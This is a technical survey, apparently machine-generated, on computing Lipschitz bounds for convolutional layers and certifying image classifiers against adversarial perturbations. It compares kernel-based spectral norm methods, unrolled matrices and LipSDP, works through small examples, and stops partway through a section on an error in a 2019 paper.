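# State space realizations of convolutional layers for Lipschitz analysis and robustness certification

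## Convolutional layers, Lipschitz constants and certified robustness

A convolutional neural network is a neural network for signals on a regular grid, such as images and audio recordings. Its main components are convolutional layers, which compute each output pixel from a small patch of input pixels and apply the same weights at every position. These networks classify images accurately, but changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can alter the predicted class. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) traces the systematic study of these altered images, called adversarial examples, to two groups working independently in 2013 and 2014.

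One defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. It makes a network harder to fool but gives no guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried. Complete formal verification provides a proof, but the problem is NP-complete for common networks, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, and its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. Another approach is to bound the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. With that bound, a guarantee for a new image takes a single evaluation of the network. A good bound is hard to obtain, and for convolutional layers researchers disagree about which mathematical description of the layer to start from.

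### The convolutional layer

In one dimension a convolutional layer turns an input signal u into an output signal y by the rule

y[i] = b + Σ K[t] u[i − t], where t runs from 0 to r.

The weights K[0], …, K[r] form the convolution kernel, and the constant b is the bias. For example, if K[0] = 2, K[1] = 3 and b = 0, each output value is twice the current input value plus three times the previous one, so the layer maps the input (1, 2, 0, 1) to (2, 7, 6, 2).

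The first of these values needs an input at position −1, which does not exist, so the layer puts a zero there. This is called zero padding. Without padding, the layer computes outputs only where the whole kernel overlaps the signal, and the output shrinks to (7, 6, 2). "Full" padding also lets the kernel extend past the far end, which adds a fifth value, 3. A layer may also have a stride, the number of positions the kernel moves between outputs. With a stride of 2, the padded example returns only (2, 6).

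If the input is a single 1 followed by zeros, the output is 2, 3 and then zeros, which is the kernel itself. Control engineers call a linear system's response to such a pulse its impulse response. A convolutional layer is a linear filter of a kind that control theorists have studied for decades, and machine learning practitioners happen to describe it by its impulse response. Gramlich, Pauli and colleagues (2023) build on this connection in *Convolutional Neural Networks as 2-D systems*.

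Practical layers have several numbers, called channels, at each position, such as the three in a colour pixel. With c_in input channels and c_out output channels, u[i] and y[i] are vectors and each K[t] is a matrix with c_out rows and c_in columns. For an image, the position i and the offset t each have two coordinates, and the sum runs over both coordinates of t. A 3 × 3 kernel that maps 3 channels to 16 therefore has 9 × 16 × 3 = 432 weights, regardless of the image size.

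Software usually departs from this formula in two ways, neither of which affects how strongly the layer amplifies a signal of unlimited extent. As *Convolutional Neural Nets in Chemical Engineering* (2021) notes, convolutional networks typically use cross-correlation, with u[i + t] in place of u[i − t], which is equivalent to storing the kernel in reverse order. Many libraries also centre the kernel on the current pixel, whereas the formula uses only the current and earlier positions. Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *LipKernel* that shifting the kernel converts one form into the other and only shifts the output.

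### The Lipschitz constant

Write ‖u‖ for the Euclidean or l2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of all entries. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(u) − f(u′)‖ ≤ L ‖u − u′‖

holds for every pair of inputs u and u′. The bias of a layer cancels in the difference on the left and plays no part. For a linear map, L is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the map can stretch a vector.

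The Lipschitz constant L of the example layer can be calculated by hand. The output is 2 times the input plus 3 times a shifted copy of the input, and shifting never increases the norm, so the output's norm is at most 2 + 3 = 5 times the input's. For a signal of one hundred ones, the output is a 2 followed by ninety-nine 5s, and its norm is about 4.98 times that of the input. This ratio approaches 5 as more ones are added, so L = 5 over signals of all lengths, though it is lower for any fixed length.

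A network alternates such layers with activation functions, which act on each number separately. The most common is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and has Lipschitz constant 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that the constant of two functions applied in succession is at most the product of their constants. The simplest network bound is based on this rule. Every feed-forward network of standard layers therefore has a finite L, unless it contains attention layers, the core component of language models.

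### From a bound to a certified radius

A classifier computes a vector F(x) with one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The scores can satisfy a Lipschitz condition, but the prediction cannot, because it jumps from one class to another at a decision boundary. Let y be the predicted class and M, the margin, be the difference between its score and the second-highest score.

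Now add a perturbation δ to the image. For any rival class j, the gap F_y − F_j is the inner product of F with a vector that has 1 in place y, −1 in place j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gap changes by at most √2 times the change in F, hence by at most √2 L ‖δ‖. Every gap was at least M to begin with, so all of them stay positive as long as

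‖δ‖ < M / (√2 L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, gave this result and a sharper variant for networks that end in a fully connected layer. The variant replaces √2 L with the product of the Lipschitz constant of the network before that layer and ‖w_y − w_j‖, the distance between the weight vectors of the two competing classes. It helps when two classes have similar weights, because a perturbation then changes their scores by similar amounts.

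To judge robustness from a margin, one must also know how fast the margin can shrink. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of two networks around one photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images. The first, an ordinary ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2 at the photograph, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. By the inequality above, the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 10.2 / (√2 × 0.07), or roughly 103. The second network has L = 1 by construction and a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

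Even 0.24 is a small distance. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. If each runs from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to this distance can change a single value by 0.24 or all of them by about 0.004, which is roughly one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

The certificate also guarantees only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so a confident but wrong prediction can be certified. Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that are both classified correctly and certified at a chosen radius.

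### Why everyone works with upper bounds

Nobody has an efficient method for computing L exactly. A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each neuron is either on or off, and each feasible combination of on and off gives a region of inputs on which the network is linear. L is the largest factor by which the network stretches distances within any region. For example, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x| and has L = 1. Multiplying the spectral norms of its two weight matrices gives √2 × √2 = 2, twice the true value, because the calculation doesn't account for the two neurons never being on together. Computing L exactly requires finding which neurons can be on together, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

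Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the l2 Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network, by a reduction from minimizing a concave quadratic function over a hypercube. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the constant with useful guarantees in the l1 and l∞ norms, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logical satisfiability problems.

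Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, extended the hardness of exact computation to every l_p norm and showed, under the same conjecture, that essentially no algorithm does better than listing all the linear regions. For networks with three or more layers, even approximating L within a constant factor is NP-hard. Restricting the network to convex functions does not help much, at least in the Euclidean norm, according to *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026).

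These theorems concern the worst case, and a particular trained network may be easier, but they explain why the field works with upper bounds. An upper bound is safe because L is in the denominator of the certified radius, so overestimating L only makes the radius too small. With an underestimate, the radius could be too large, and we could certify images whose classification an attacker can change.

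A loose upper bound on the Lipschitz constant still gives valid certificates, but doubling the bound halves every certified radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured this looseness on a small network with ordinary training. Their upper bound was about 40 times the largest gradient they could find, which they used as an estimate of the true constant. They also found a factor of 1.13 between the global constant and the constant near each image, and a factor of 1.82 between the resulting radius and the smallest successful attack. Together, the three factors make the certified radius roughly 80 times smaller than the distance to an adversarial example, and almost all of that gap comes from the looseness of the bound. Because the true constant was only estimated from below, the factor of 40 may somewhat overstate the looseness.

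However, a tighter bound cannot give every network a useful certificate. The ResNet-56 above loses its margin within 0.07, so no valid certificate for that image can exceed 0.07. Brau and colleagues argue more generally that useful certificates need both a known Lipschitz constant and training that pushes decision boundaries away from the data.

### Linear matrix inequalities and semidefinite programs

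Most of the tighter bounds in this literature come from solving semidefinite programs (SDPs). An SDP minimizes a linear function of some unknown numbers subject to one or more linear matrix inequalities (LMIs). An LMI requires a symmetric matrix to be positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues, where each entry of the matrix is a linear function of the unknowns plus a constant. SDPs are convex, and standard solvers can solve them in polynomial time.

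The example layer supplies a case small enough for pencil and paper. On signals with just two entries, with zero padding at the start, the layer multiplies its input by the matrix W with rows (2, 0) and (3, 2). A number g is a Lipschitz bound for W if ‖Wu‖² ≤ g² ‖u‖² for all u, which is the same as requiring that g²I − WᵀW be positive semidefinite, where I is the identity matrix. Write γ for g², so that the unknown enters linearly. WᵀW has rows (13, 6) and (6, 4), and the LMI asks that the matrix with rows

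(γ − 13, −6)
(−6, γ − 4)

have no negative eigenvalue. For a 2-by-2 symmetric matrix this means that both diagonal entries and the determinant are at least zero. The determinant is (γ − 13)(γ − 4) − 36 = (γ − 1)(γ − 16), so the conditions hold together exactly when γ ≥ 16. The SDP "minimize γ subject to this LMI" has the solution γ = 16, and the Lipschitz constant is g = 4. The input (2, 1) attains it: the layer returns (4, 8), which is four times as long.

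For a single matrix, an SDP is an elaborate way to compute a spectral norm. SDPs become worthwhile for whole networks, where the LMI can include extra unknowns that encode properties of the activation functions, such as ReLU's slope always lying between 0 and 1. A 2019 method called LipSDP did this for fully connected networks, in which every neuron in a layer receives every output of the previous layer. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024) note that SDP methods in general give tighter bounds but require more computation. The amount of computation depends largely on the size of the matrix in the LMI, which in turn depends on how one writes down the convolution.

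### Three descriptions of one layer

The kernel (2, 3) is one description of the example layer. A second is the unrolled matrix, which for signals with four entries is a 4-by-4 matrix with 2s on the diagonal, 3s just below it and zeros elsewhere. The third is a state space realization, which computes the output step by step using a small memory called the state. Here the state holds the previous input value. At each step the layer outputs twice the current value plus three times the previous one, then stores the current value in the state. For images, the corresponding realization is the Roesser model, which carries one state along each of the two directions.

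All three descriptions define the same function, so the layer's sensitivity is the same whichever one we use. Each makes different proofs convenient. The unrolled matrix describes the layer for only one signal length, which is why the SDP above returned 4, while the constant for signals of every length is 5.

The preference for the third description comes from a group of control theorists around Frank Allgöwer at the University of Stuttgart. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer wrote in 2024 that state space realizations are "more amenable to analysis using tools from robust control" than convolution kernels. Robust control is the branch of control theory that proves guarantees for systems with uncertain or nonlinear parts. They cited the 2023 paper by Gramlich and colleagues, which introduced the two-dimensional state space view of convolutional networks. In a companion paper, *State space representations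 of the Roesser type for convolutional layers* (2024), the same three authors explained that many of control theory's tools, including those based on LMIs, "require a state space representation".

The 2023 paper's main efficiency argument is against a different alternative, the unrolled matrix. Gramlich and colleagues object that this matrix is highly sparse and repetitive, makes existing methods intractable for large inputs, and discards a convolutional network's ability to process images of any size. An earlier paper by Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks* (2022), made the same case for audio-like signals, where the size of the state space description depends on the channels and the kernel but not on the length of the signal. These are good reasons to prefer state space to unrolling, but they do not by themselves show that state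 space beats methods that work on the kernel directly, so the 2024 wording needs a separate defence.

Those kernel methods are popular in machine learning. Brau and colleagues survey a decade of them, from spectral normalization (Miyato and colleagues, 2018), which divides a kernel by an estimate of its spectral norm, to constructions that use the Fourier transform to constrain the layer at each spatial frequency. Most of these researchers want to build networks with a small Lipschitz constant from the start, and they accept layer-by-layer bounds for speed.

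The unrolled matrix has fewer outright advocates. Researchers use it to apply SDP methods designed for fully connected networks to convolutional layers, as Aquino and colleagues did in 2022 and Pauli and colleagues did before they turned to state space. The other two camps overlap somewhat. In *LipKernel*, Pauli and colleagues use a state space model to derive their constraints during training, but the finished network runs as a standard convolutional network with ordinary kernels.

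## The case for bounding each convolution kernel directly

Kernel-based methods compute the spectral norm of each layer from its kernel and then multiply the norms. The product can be a loose bound for the whole network, but the approach is very hard to improve on for a single layer. An exact formula gives the layer's norm on images of unlimited size, and that norm is also an upper bound for smaller images.

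### The spectral norm as a maximum over frequencies

Suppose a one-dimensional signal extends without end in both directions, and the input is a pure wave, u[i] = v e^{jωi}. Here ω is the frequency, v is a vector with one entry per channel, and j is the square root of −1. Leaving out the bias, the layer's output is

Σ K[t] v e^{jω(i − t)} = F(ω) v e^{jωi}, with F(ω) = Σ K[t] e^{−jωt}.

The output is a wave of the same frequency, except that the matrix F(ω) has multiplied v. This matrix is the Fourier transform of the kernel. Any signal of finite energy is a superposition of waves, and by Parseval's theorem its squared norm is the average of the energies at the separate frequencies. Because the layer treats each frequency on its own, it can't stretch a signal by more than the largest stretch at any single frequency. A long enough train of waves at the worst frequency comes as close to that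 factor as we like. Hence

spectral norm = max over ω of σ₁(F(ω)),

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of a matrix, which equals its spectral norm. For images, ω has two coordinates and the argument is the same.

For the kernel (1, 1), F(ω) = 1 + e^{−jω}, which has magnitude 2|cos(ω/2)|. The maximum is 2, at ω = 0, where the wave is constant. At ω = π the wave alternates between 1 and −1, and the layer removes it. For the kernel (1, −1), the magnitude is 2|sin(ω/2)|. The norm is again 2, but this layer doubles alternating signals and removes constant ones. The kernel (2, 3) from the previous section has its maximum at ω = 0, where F = 2 + 3 = 5, as calculated earlier.

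The maximum over frequencies is an upper bound on the norm of a zero-padded layer for images of every finite size. Applying such a layer is equivalent to surrounding the image with infinitely many zeros, running the layer over the result and keeping only the outputs we need. Adding zeros leaves the image's norm unchanged, and discarding outputs can't raise the norm of the output. The bound therefore also holds for layers with a stride, which discard more outputs. Araujo, Negrevergne and colleagues (2020), in *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory*, proved the single-channel version for images using the theory of Toeplitz matrices, which have constant diagonals. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) uses the same argument in matrix form (deleting rows and columns can't raise a spectral norm) and adds that the layer's norm converges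 to the maximum over frequencies as the image grows.

So the state space description has no monopoly on size independence, since the kernel formula doesn't involve the image at all.

### Exact values under circular padding

Using the formula requires finding the maximum. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018) did this in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* by assuming circular padding, in which the kernel wraps around from one edge of the image to the opposite edge. Only waves that complete a whole number of cycles fit on such a loop, so an image n pixels wide has only n frequencies to check in each direction, the multiples of 2π/n.

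Their algorithm pads the kernel with zeros to the size of the image and takes its two-dimensional Fourier transform for every pair of input and output channels. It then groups the results into n² small matrices, one per frequency, each with c_out rows and c_in columns. Together, the singular values of these matrices are exactly those of the layer. The algorithm fits in two lines of Python. With m input and m output channels, it takes on the order of n²m²(m + log n) operations, whereas decomposing the unrolled matrix directly takes on the order of n⁶m³.

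That still takes a lot of computation during training. Sedghi and colleagues ran the method only once every 100 steps, clipping singular values above a limit, and lowered the test error of a residual network on CIFAR-10 from 6.2% to 5.3%. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) tried it as a penalty throughout training in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, and an epoch took about 6,750 seconds instead of 11.

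But most networks use zero padding, and the circular norm can be too low for them. For example, for the kernel (1, −1) on signals with three entries, the circular frequencies are 0, 2π/3 and 4π/3. These miss the peak of the frequency response at π, so the circular norm is 2 sin(π/3) ≈ 1.73. With zero padding, the layer maps (4, −5, 2) to (4, −9, 7), whose Euclidean norm is 1.80 times as large, so a certificate based on 1.73 would be invalid.

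The gap between circular and zero padding is usually small in trained networks. Delattre and colleagues compared the two on ResNet-18 and found that most layers agreed to within 1%. The gap grew with kernel size and shrank as the image got larger. Their table includes a layer where the circular bound (4.39) is below the zero-padded reference (4.41), although they wrote that the bound was always above it.

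Multiplying the largest sampled value by a correction factor gives an upper bound on the true maximum. This works because F(ω) is a sum of a few low-frequency sinusoids, so it can't rise much between closely spaced frequencies. For a single-channel k × k kernel and S equally spaced frequencies in each direction, the factor is 1/(1 − α), where α = 2⌊k/2⌋/S. Araujo and colleagues use ten samples in each direction for a 3 × 3 kernel, which gives α = 0.2 and a factor of 1.25.

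### Bounds that need only the kernel

Before the Fourier method, researchers often placed the kernel's weight matrices side by side in one wide matrix and used its norm to estimate the layer's norm, as spectral normalization does in its original form. This estimate can be too small. For the kernel (1, 1), the wide matrix is the single row (1, 1), whose norm is √2, while the layer's norm is 2.

In *Fantastic Four*, Singla and Feizi (2019) turned the estimate into a bound. For a kernel of height h and width w, F(ω) is the wide matrix times a tall matrix that stacks hw identity matrices, each multiplied by a complex number of magnitude 1. The tall matrix has norm √(hw), so the layer's norm is at most √(hw) times the norm of the wide matrix. The bound for (1, 1) is exactly √2 × √2 = 2, and for (2, 3) it is √2 × √13 ≈ 5.10, while the true value is 5. Stacking the weight matrices vertically, or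 arranging them in a grid in either of two orders, gives three more such bounds, and Singla and Feizi take the smallest of the four.

The computation needed for the bound is proportional to the number of weights, c_in c_out hw, and doesn't depend on the size of the image. On a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the bound took about 0.03 seconds for most layers, while the Fourier method took between 3 and 16 seconds. The bound exceeded the exact value by 81% in the first layer (28.89 against 15.92) and by up to 55% in the others. Singla and Feizi analysed circular padding, but the argument above works at every frequency, so it also covers zero padding. Yi proved this in *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020), which also approximates the singular values of a layer without wrap-around by adjusting those of the circular layer.

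Araujo and colleagues took a different shortcut, called LipBound. They find each output channel's peak response over all frequencies, then take the square root of the sum of the squared peaks. This is very fast and applies directly to zero-padded convolutions, but it assumes that one input can drive every output channel to its peak at once. In the ResNet-18 comparison by Delattre and colleagues, the bound was 1.4 to 7.7 times the reference value and generally loosest in the layers with the most channels, although Araujo and colleagues had described it as tight.

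The most accurate bound at this low cost comes from Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024), in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*. They treat the kernel as a four-dimensional array, or tensor, with one index each for output channel, input channel, row and column. Its tensor norm ‖K‖_σ is the largest value of

|Σ K[a, b, p, q] x_a y_b z_p w_q|

over complex vectors x, y, z and w of length 1. The spectral norm of the layer has almost the same form. The difference is that z and w must be waves, of lengths √h and √w, instead of arbitrary vectors. Allowing arbitrary vectors of those lengths can only raise the maximum, so

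‖K‖_σ ≤ spectral norm ≤ √(hw) ‖K‖_σ.

The upper bound holds for any padding. It never exceeds Singla and Feizi's bound, because the tensor norm of an array is at most the norm of any matrix reshaped from that array. The algorithm computes the tensor norm by cycling through the four vectors, solving for each one while holding the other three fixed.

On random kernels, the bound of Grishina and colleagues overshot the true norm by 1% to 13%, while the four-reshaping bound overshot it by 65% to 165%. On the 3 × 3 layers of ResNet-18 with stride 1, their bound overshot by 1% to 43%. Using it as a training penalty raised the time per epoch from 141.0 to 143.6 seconds. The bound also covers strided layers, because a layer with stride s can be rewritten as a layer with stride 1, a smaller kernel and s² times as many input channels. In the first layer of ResNet-18, where the stride of 2 lowers the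 true norm to 8.2, the stride-aware bound is 14.9 and the four-reshaping bound, which does not account for strides, is 28.9.

The four-reshaping bound, as computed, may not be valid in a proof because it relies on power iteration, which estimates a matrix's norm by repeatedly applying the matrix and its transpose to a vector. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives too small a value. Delattre and colleagues recorded a case in ResNet-18 where the computed upper bound for one layer was 2.03, below the reference value of 2.05. The tensor algorithm has the same problem and can also converge to a local maximum, so Grishina and colleagues recommend restarting it several times.

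### Gram iteration

Delattre and colleagues designed their 2023 method to approach the spectral norm from above. The method starts with a matrix G and repeatedly replaces it with G*G, its conjugate transpose times itself. Each step squares the singular values, so the largest soon dwarfs the rest. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of squares of all entries, which equals the sum of squares of the singular values. It is therefore never below the spectral norm, and it ends up almost equal to it. Taking the appropriate root then undoes the squaring.

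The 2-by-2 matrix from the previous section, with rows (2, 0) and (3, 2), has singular values 4 and 1 and a Frobenius norm of √17 ≈ 4.12. After one step, the singular values are 16 and 1, and the estimate is the square root of √257, or about 4.004. A second step gives about 4.000008. On random 2,000-by-1,000 matrices, Delattre and colleagues reached the limit of numerical precision in fewer than 15 steps, while power iteration needed more than 2,000, and up to 5,000 in some runs.

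For a convolution, the method runs on all the small Fourier matrices at once. On ResNet-18, it matched the exact circular values to about two decimal places and took 0.04 seconds for the whole network, compared with 185 seconds for full singular value decompositions. Its drawback is memory use, because the number of small matrices still grows with the image size. Grishina and colleagues ran out of memory on their hardware when they tried it as a penalty during training.

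*Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) gives two ways to get a guaranteed bound under zero padding. The simpler one multiplies the circular result by a correction factor like the one above. Because the method takes high roots, the factor shrinks to (1/(1 − α))^(2^−t), where t is the step number and α = 2^t⌊k/2⌋/n. For a 3 × 3 kernel on an image 224 pixels wide, with t = 5, the factor is about 1.005. With the same theorem, one can compute a bound on a small grid and transfer it to a much larger image.

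The second way convolves the kernel with its own mirror image instead of using the Fourier transform. For the kernel (2, 3), the result is (6, 13, 6), whose absolute values sum to 25, and the square root of 25 is 5, the exact norm. Most kernels need several rounds, and each round nearly doubles the kernel's width, so a 3 × 3 kernel grows to 129 × 129 after six. In tests on small zero-padded layers, this version was the most accurate, while power iteration still underestimated the true norm after 100 rounds.

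For some time, the exact methods did not cover strided layers. *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports no practical algorithm for listing their singular values and instead uses power iteration for the largest and smallest. According to Grishina and colleagues, Senderovich and colleagues extended the Fourier formula to arbitrary strides in 2022.

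Recent work has mostly applied these results. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) gives closed-form singular values for circular layers with one input and one output channel. One of them is always the absolute value of the sum of the kernel's weights, and it is the largest when all the weights are positive, as with (2, 3). *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (2026) defines layers directly by their Fourier coefficients, so the exact norm takes almost no computation. There is little left to gain on the norm of one layer, and the open problem is how to handle several layers.

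### The product bound and why it is loose

If a network applies f₁ and then f₂, with Lipschitz constants L₁ and L₂, then for any two inputs

‖f₂(f₁(u)) − f₂(f₁(u′))‖ ≤ L₂ ‖f₁(u) − f₁(u′)‖ ≤ L₂ L₁ ‖u − u′‖.

Repeating this for every layer gives the product bound. ReLU contributes a factor of 1. A residual block, which adds its input to the output of a few layers, contributes a factor of at most 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of those layers.

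Errors in the individual norms multiply too. An excess of 30% per layer becomes a factor of 86 over 17 layers. Delattre and colleagues measured the effect on networks trained on ImageNet by dividing each method's product bound by the one that power iteration gives under zero padding:

| Network | Delattre and colleagues | Singla and Feizi | Araujo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 1.14 | 23.9 | 4.9 × 10⁹ |
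| ResNet-18 | 1.47 | 87.9 | 3.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| ResNet-152 | 1.92 | about 84,000 | 2.9 × 10⁹⁶ |

Overestimating the norm of one layer by a factor of 1.5 is tolerable, but these factors multiply across layers, so only nearly exact methods are accurate enough for a deep network. Even an accurate product of the layer norms can be far above the network's Lipschitz constant.

The first inequality in the chain is an equality only if f₂ stretches the difference it receives by its full Lipschitz constant, and the second only if f₁ does the same with the difference between its inputs. Usually no pair of inputs meets both conditions, because the signal that one layer stretches most need not produce the signal that the next layer stretches most. The kernels (1, 1) and (1, −1) are an extreme case, since each removes the signal that the other doubles. The product of their norms is 4, but applying them in succession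 without an activation gives the kernel (1, 0, −1), whose norm is 2.

Activations make the product bound looser. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu et al., 2026) gives the example y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y). Since y is never negative, z is always zero, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0, but the product bound is a million. The paper also constructs ReLU networks with d hidden neurons whose product bound grows in proportion to d, while the true constant can be anything from zero to order d, depending only on the biases. Methods that ignore the biases, including the usual semidefinite programs, cannot tell these networks apart.

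Some of the product bound's looseness comes from how the weights are scaled. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged but can change the product bound a lot. Kuang and colleagues searched for the best rescaling of a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits from MNIST. This lowered the product bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. A fast semidefinite method gave a bound of 17.88 in just under five minutes, so rescaling alone closed a little more than half of the gap between the original product bound and the semidefinite bound.

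The same paper contains the best recent defence of the product bound. Published estimates of its looseness range from a factor of 100 to more than 10²⁰, but Kuang and colleagues argue that these figures come from networks trained without regard to the bound. Many different weights give the same function, and penalizing the product can lead training to weights for which the bound is tight. They prove this for a toy network of square linear layers that together compute the identity, where the smallest possible product is 1, the true Lipschitz constant.

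The MNIST experiments combined the penalty with a new activation that returns both the cosine and the sine of its input. This combination reached a lower training loss than four established Lipschitz-constrained designs at seven of ten target bounds. With ReLU and the same penalty, the loss was lower than for all four designs only at the three loosest targets, so much of the improvement comes from the activation. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method, and MNIST is an easy problem. The result is encouraging for people who can choose how to train a network, but it doesn't help certify an existing ordinary ReLU network.

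For such a network, we would like to track which signals each layer stretches as well as how much it stretches them. For two consecutive linear layers, we can multiply their Fourier transforms at each frequency and then take the maximum. For (1, 1) and (1, −1), this gives the correct value of 2. The method fails when there is a ReLU between the layers, because ReLU mixes frequencies. It turns the alternating signal 1, −1, 1, −1 into 1, 0, 1, 0, which is half the original signal plus a constant 1/2, so the output contains a frequency that the input did not. Kernel-based methods cannot follow a signal through this step. They use only the fact that ReLU never increases distances, so they lose all information about direction at every activation. A tighter bound needs a single condition that covers several layers and the activations between them.

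## The case for writing the convolution as one large matrix

For images of a fixed size, a convolutional layer multiplies its input by a matrix, just as a fully connected layer does. If we write that matrix out, we can treat a convolutional network as a fully connected one and apply LipSDP, which covers several layers and their activations with a single condition. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced LipSDP for fully connected networks in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, and noted in their conclusion that it also certifies convolutional networks once the convolutions are unrolled into matrices. The first SDP bounds for convolutional networks were obtained this way.

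### The unrolled matrix

For the kernel (2, 3), zero padding and four pixels, the unrolled matrix has the rows

(2, 0, 0, 0)  
(3, 2, 0, 0)  
(0, 3, 2, 0)  
(0, 0, 3, 2)

Each row computes one output pixel, and the kernel shifts one place to the right from each row to the next. Multiplying the matrix by the input (1, 2, 0, 1) gives (2, 7, 6, 2), as the convolution formula did earlier. Circular padding only puts a 3 in the top right corner, and a stride of 2 only deletes the second and fourth rows. With several channels, each number becomes a c_out × c_in block. For an image, we list the pixels row by row, and the matrix becomes a Toeplitz arrangement of smaller Toeplitz matrices.

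The spectral norm of this matrix is about 4.70, between the 4 for two pixels and the 5 for signals of unlimited length.

*Neural network training under semidefinite constraints* (Pauli, Funcke et al., 2022) uses unrolled matrices to constrain a convolutional network during training. The matrix in the paper's lemma is circulant, so it describes circular padding. A zero-padded network needs the Toeplitz version, because the circulant matrix's norm can underestimate that of a zero-padded convolution.

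### A constraint on the activations

Consider one neuron and two different inputs to its activation function. Let z be the difference between the inputs and w the difference between the outputs. The line through any two points on the graph of ReLU or tanh has a slope between 0 and 1, so w always lies between 0 and z. Therefore w and z − w never have opposite signs, and

w(z − w) ≥ 0.

The product is zero if the ReLU is on for both inputs, because w = z, or off for both, because w = 0. If the inputs are 3 and −1, then z = 4, w = 3 and the product is 3.

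Control theorists call this an incremental quadratic constraint because it is a quadratic inequality in the differences. For slopes between α and β, it becomes (w − αz)(βz − w) ≥ 0. The sigmoid, for example, has slopes between 0 and 1/4.

The product bound uses only w² ≤ z², which also allows w = −z. The slope constraint is w² ≤ wz, so an activation can shrink a difference but never reverse its sign. LipSDP is tighter because it uses this stronger constraint.

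### The LipSDP inequality

A network with one hidden layer computes f(x) = W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where φ applies the activation function to each neuron. If two inputs differ by d, the values before the activations differ by z = W₁d and the outputs differ by W₂w, where the vector w is the difference between the values after the activations. The biases don't appear in these differences because they are the same for both inputs and cancel.

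Each neuron i satisfies wᵢ(zᵢ − wᵢ) ≥ 0. We can multiply this inequality by any number λᵢ ≥ 0, called a multiplier, and add up the results. With the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix Λ, the sum is

wᵀΛ(W₁d − w) ≥ 0.

To prove that g is a Lipschitz bound, we need g²‖d‖² − ‖W₂w‖² ≥ 0 for every d and w that the network can produce. It is enough to find multipliers for which

g²‖d‖² − ‖W₂w‖² ≥ 2wᵀΛ(W₁d − w)

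holds for all vectors d and w whatsoever, because the right-hand side is never negative for differences that really occur. Moving everything to the left gives a quadratic form in d and w. It is never negative exactly when the matrix with block rows

(g²I, −W₁ᵀΛ)  
(−ΛW₁, 2Λ − W₂ᵀW₂)

is positive semidefinite. The weights are fixed, so this matrix is linear in g² and the multipliers. Minimizing g² is therefore an SDP, and a solver finds the best multipliers.

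Deeper networks work the same way, with one vector of differences and one set of multipliers per hidden layer. For two hidden layers, the block rows are

(g²I, −W₁ᵀΛ₁, 0)  
(−Λ₁W₁, 2Λ₁, −W₂ᵀΛ₂)  
(0, −Λ₂W₂, 2Λ₂ − W₃ᵀW₃)

The zeros appear because each layer interacts directly only with its neighbours. The solver still optimizes all the multipliers together, so the bound accounts for how the layers combine.

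### An example with an exact answer

For the earlier example f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the Lipschitz constant is 1 and the product bound is 2. Here W₁ is a column with entries 1 and −1, and W₂ is the row (1, 1). With both multipliers equal to 1 and g = 1, the LipSDP matrix has the rows

(1, −1, 1)  
(−1, 1, −1)  
(1, −1, 1)

Its quadratic form is (d − w₁ + w₂)², which is never negative, so LipSDP proves a Lipschitz bound of 1, the lowest valid bound.

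The whole proof fits in one identity:

d² − (w₁ + w₂)² = (d − w₁ + w₂)² + 2w₁(d − w₁) + 2w₂(−d − w₂).

The last two terms are the slope constraints of the two neurons, so the right-hand side is at least zero and the output changes by at most |d|. The product bound allows w₁ and w₂ to both equal d, which would double the difference. The slope constraints rule this out because w₁ must have the sign of d and w₂ the opposite sign.

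### An error in the 2019 paper

Fazlyab and colleagues did not originally require Λ to be diagonal. They proposed three versions of their method. LipSDP-Layer has one multiplier per layer, LipSDP-Neuron has one per neuron, and LipSDP-Network adds one for every pair of neurons. The pair terms relied on all neurons applying the same function. The inputs and outputs of two neurons are then two points on the same curve, and the slope constraint holds between them.

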